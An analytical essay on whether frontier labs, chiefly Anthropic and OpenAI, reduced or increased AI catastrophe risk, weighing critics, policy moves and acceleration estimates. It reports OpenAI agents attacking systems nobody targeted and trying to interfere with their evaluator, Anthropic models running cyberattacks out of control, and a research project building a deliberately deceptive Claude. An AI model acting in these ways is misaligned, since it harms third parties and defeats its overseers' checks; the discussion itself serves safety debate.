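Anthropic's founders had argued that safety research needs strong models, and some of the company's work supports that argument. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, set out to build a deceptive version of Claude. It would have a public goal of answering helpfully and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether training on human feedback would remove the deception.

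Jared Kaplan warned Hubinger that the behavior might disappear in training. Hubinger replied that if it did, they might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Claude was well behind GPT-4 at the time, so they didn't have to lead the field to run the experiment.

Anthropic has argued for stronger rules than the US government wants. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The company has also called for governments to have the authority to intervene when a system is too risky to deploy. But according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, the two states whose laws Anthropic lists among its policy's successes. Both accounts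 could be true, because a company can support a rule that makes it publish a safety plan and resist a more burdensome one.

Anthropic has also turned down business. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it risked a $200 million deal by refusing to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In April 2026 it kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model might find and exploit unpatched flaws in widely used software. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) credits the company for neither decision and calls its story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality".

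The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic will give up a lot for a principle. It also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. OpenAI promptly took the business, so in this case it gained more by ignoring Anthropic's standard than it would have by copying it.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay arguing for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had "sought a middle way" by trying to build AI without being reckless, but he had become convinced that this was not cautious enough. According to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, one of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

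His other reason was an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warns that more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

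Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each lab admits outside evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own and to give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too.

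Two competitors had never agreed so quickly on a safety measure that lets outsiders see so much.

OpenAI took months to follow Anthropic's scaling policy. The evaluators would matter most if labs agreed to slow down, because each lab would need a way to check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

That agreement is much harder to reach. Amodei wants American antitrust law relaxed so that competitors can coordinate. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody to ask for such a waiver. Musk endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a lab can still use it internally to build the next one.

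Experts in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggest that the call for caution could also win the labs political influence and appeal to investors. These possible benefits don't make the warning false. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti considered the charge that Anthropic's fears were a commercial tactic and concluded that its leaders were sincere.

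### The break with Anthropic

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models got out of control and carried out cyberattacks in 2026, so the company with the strongest reputation for safety had failed to contain its own systems. These incidents gave Amodei evidence for slowing down, but they are also evidence against the claim that careful labs can keep control of what they build.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September did further damage. He had spent three years at OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, and had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation. According to a Greek summary of his *Wall Street Journal* interview, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He left because he no longer believed any company could safely build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

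Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The two men disagreed mainly about what to do.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published its MisAnthropic Statement. It accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing "to build it first", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). At least 80 prominent people had signed by then. The center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* later put the number above 1,000.

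In 2017, one of the signatories, Max Tegmark, had counted OpenAI's creation as an encouraging development. He now accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors about AI self-improvement. In its prospectus, Anthropic does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next, and presents it as a possible competitive advantage. It also acknowledges there that letting AI design its successors without supervision would be unsafe.

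The signatories can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic. They include people who want faster AI as well as people who want it slowed, and one of them co-founded xAI, a competitor.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this even if they thought Anthropic took more precautions than other labs, because if several labs are heading towards something dangerous, the one in front is the most likely to reach it first.

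At the protest on 19 November, Coxon said Anthropic should lobby for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. He told AFP that the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement itself, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Police arrested about four people after members of the group Stop AI blocked the entrance, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

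The Center for AI Safety thinks safety organisations would voice more criticism if they did not fear losing money or jobs. It exaggerates when it describes Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the field's only funder, since Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have paid for much of the field's work. But the fear is plausible, so an organisation's silence is poor evidence that it approves.

### The verdicts

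Oliver Habryka, who would prefer a world without any of the three labs, thought the case for Anthropic depended largely on whether its leaders could be trusted. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which reproduces messages from January 2023, he described the company's plan as being the good guys, doing a lot of capabilities research and so having a seat at the table when AI becomes dangerous. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but FTX had collapsed two months earlier, and he felt only slightly better able to judge the character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's. Without trust in them, he wrote, supporting Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

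Both sides can cite Anthropic's record since then. Its leaders refused the Pentagon, even though this hurt the company considerably, but they also dropped the promise to pause. By November 2026 Habryka worried that being a public company would push Anthropic to develop AI more aggressively.

Remmelt Ellen is harsher, calling Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists because they sped up AI and justified it with safety arguments he considers flawed. He sees no safety breakthrough at Anthropic, or in its founders' earlier work, that could make up for the lost time. One reader objected that the label suggests the founders wanted acceleration for its own sake.

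Ellen also believes that nobody can keep an AGI under control in the long run. If he is right, research on controlling it has little value and can justify almost no speed-up. A LessWrong commenter who argued with him thought that practical work on current models could succeed, and that it was therefore vital to have worried people inside the labs. The two agreed that this was their real disagreement, which more evidence about GPT-3 or Claude would not have settled.

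Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he accepts much of the case against the labs. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He also thinks that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. Yet he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. In his view, a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how to test for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He expects this to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, but is "less sure than I'd like to be".

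Carlsmith adds that someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, which is a defence of joining a lab but not of founding one. He also wants Anthropic to be ready to leave the AI race if necessary, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, said in 2025 that Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. A year later he protested outside Anthropic's office. Liron Shapira, debating him, accused the company of "tractability washing", meaning that when a safety-minded company builds AI, it makes the problem look manageable and so makes it acceptable for everyone else to build AI too. If he is right, part of Anthropic's influence on safety is negative.

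Tyler Cowen, who admires the influence that Habryka regrets, warned in Marginal Revolution that the people who predict doom are "the greatest accelerationists", partly because their talk of catastrophe would put AI under the control of the national security establishment. The Pentagon's attempt to dictate terms to Anthropic fits his prediction fairly well, though the armed forces would presumably have wanted the technology even if no one had called it dangerous.

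Other critics reject the terms of the argument. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, does not think human extinction is the right way to frame AI safety. Heidy Khlaaf says in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first policy and neglected the harms of AI already in use, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, points out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

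These critics don't see the loss of a year to prepare for superintelligence as the main harm the labs did, and they see little benefit in a policy on catastrophic risk. Showing that Anthropic reduced the risk of extinction wouldn't answer their objection. They could still agree with Ellen that the companies released models too quickly.

### Did early release give useful warning?

Some defenders think that releasing language models early was good for safety, even if it sped AI up, because it let people see what was coming while the models were still weak. They also think that if the same advance had come later, when chips were cheaper and more plentiful, developers could have used the spare computing power all at once and jumped suddenly to much more capable systems. For these reasons, the commenter who argued with Ellen thought that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better.

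ChatGPT's release drew attention to the dangers of AI in a way that a research paper probably would not have. Within six months, Altman was asking Congress to regulate the industry. Two weeks after that, executives from the leading labs, including Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*. The Center for AI Safety organised that statement three and a half years before it organised the one against Anthropic.

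Early release gave people more time to study real models before AGI only if it moved AGI forward by less than it moved the models forward. If language models and AGI both arrived 18 months sooner than they otherwise would have, people gained no extra time.

| AGI arrives sooner by | Total time lost before AGI | Extra time with working language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 17 months |
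| 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | None |

In the first row, the gain in safety is well worth the time lost, and Paul Christiano's small estimates of acceleration imply roughly this case. In the last row, the warning and the danger both come 18 months sooner, so nobody gains any time to work with real models. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so the defence depends on how much the labs sped up AI, which is still disputed.

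The fear of a sudden jump seems overstated for a delay of this length. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as it plausibly does, the same money buys about 1.5 times as much computing after 18 months. Under the scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, this would cut a model's loss by only about 2 per cent. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster, but largely because companies spent more, and the success of language models was a major reason they did. Without that success, much of the spare computing power would not have existed.

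A jump in spending is more worrying, because a rich company that discovered the value of language models later could have gone very quickly from a small model to an enormous one. But companies also rapidly increased their spending after ChatGPT, so early release did not prevent a jump.

A warning is also useful only if people act on it in time. Researchers did gain several years of experience with real models, and Amodei calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in the US federal government. Its laboratory trial on biological risk also shows that models can improve faster than anyone can finish studying them. A fast race takes away some of the time that the early warning provided.

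Anthropic can't easily defend early releases as a way to warn people while also claiming credit for holding back the first Claude. By that reasoning, keeping Claude private in 2022 delayed the warning. Crediting Anthropic with avoiding a race by waiting also implies that OpenAI did harm by releasing ChatGPT.

### How much risk would the labs have to remove?

Weighing the gain against the loss requires knowing how much preparation time the labs took away, how much each lost year raises the chance of catastrophe, and how much the labs' presence lowers it. With invented numbers, for example, if the labs shortened the time to prepare by 1.5 years and each lost year adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the lost time adds 3 points. The labs' presence must then remove more than 3 points for the world to be safer overall.

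The required reduction changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Time lost | Each year adds 0.5 points | Each year adds 2 points | Each year adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 years | 0.75 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |

If the chance of catastrophe would have been 10 per cent without the labs, and the lost time adds three points, the labs have to remove almost a quarter of the resulting risk just to bring it back to 10 per cent. They also can't count on being in a position to help. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that their presence makes any difference, they have to remove 10 of the 13 points in the cases where it does.

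The time lost is the only one of these numbers that anyone can estimate from evidence, and only roughly. The ranges of six to 18 months for OpenAI and two to six months for Anthropic apply to particular capabilities, not to AGI.

Nobody can measure how much a lost year adds to the risk, and experts have no record of past AI catastrophes to check their opinions against. The amount depends on what researchers and governments would have done with the year, and on when it was lost. If Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, a year lost before ChatGPT may have added much less risk than a year lost close to AGI would.

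The risk that the labs removed is even harder to estimate. We can count the companies that copied Anthropic's policy and, in time, the incidents that embedded evaluators report. But nobody knows how to estimate how many percentage points of risk 11 safety frameworks remove, and if Shapira is right, some of the labs' influence increased the risk.

Estimates of the safety gained and the time lost also have to make the same assumption about what would have happened without the labs. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, a LessWrong post, argues that the labs would not be easy to replace, because believers founded them when AGI was a taboo subject and the profits were doubtful. If so, AI would have arrived later without them, which makes the time lost larger. A defender of the labs can reply that Google would have built the same models on the same dates. That reduces the time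 lost to almost nothing, but the defender then has to show that Google would have been less careful with the models.

The result also depends on whether the labs are judged together. If each year of speedup adds 2 points of risk, and AGI was brought forward by as much as language models were, OpenAI's speedup of six to 18 months would add 1 to 3 points, and Anthropic's of two to six months would add between a third of a point and 1 point. Judged separately, Anthropic would have much less added risk to offset, and most of the policies described here are its own. But several of its founders did the work at OpenAI that made GPT-3 arrive sooner, and Ellen counts that against them too.
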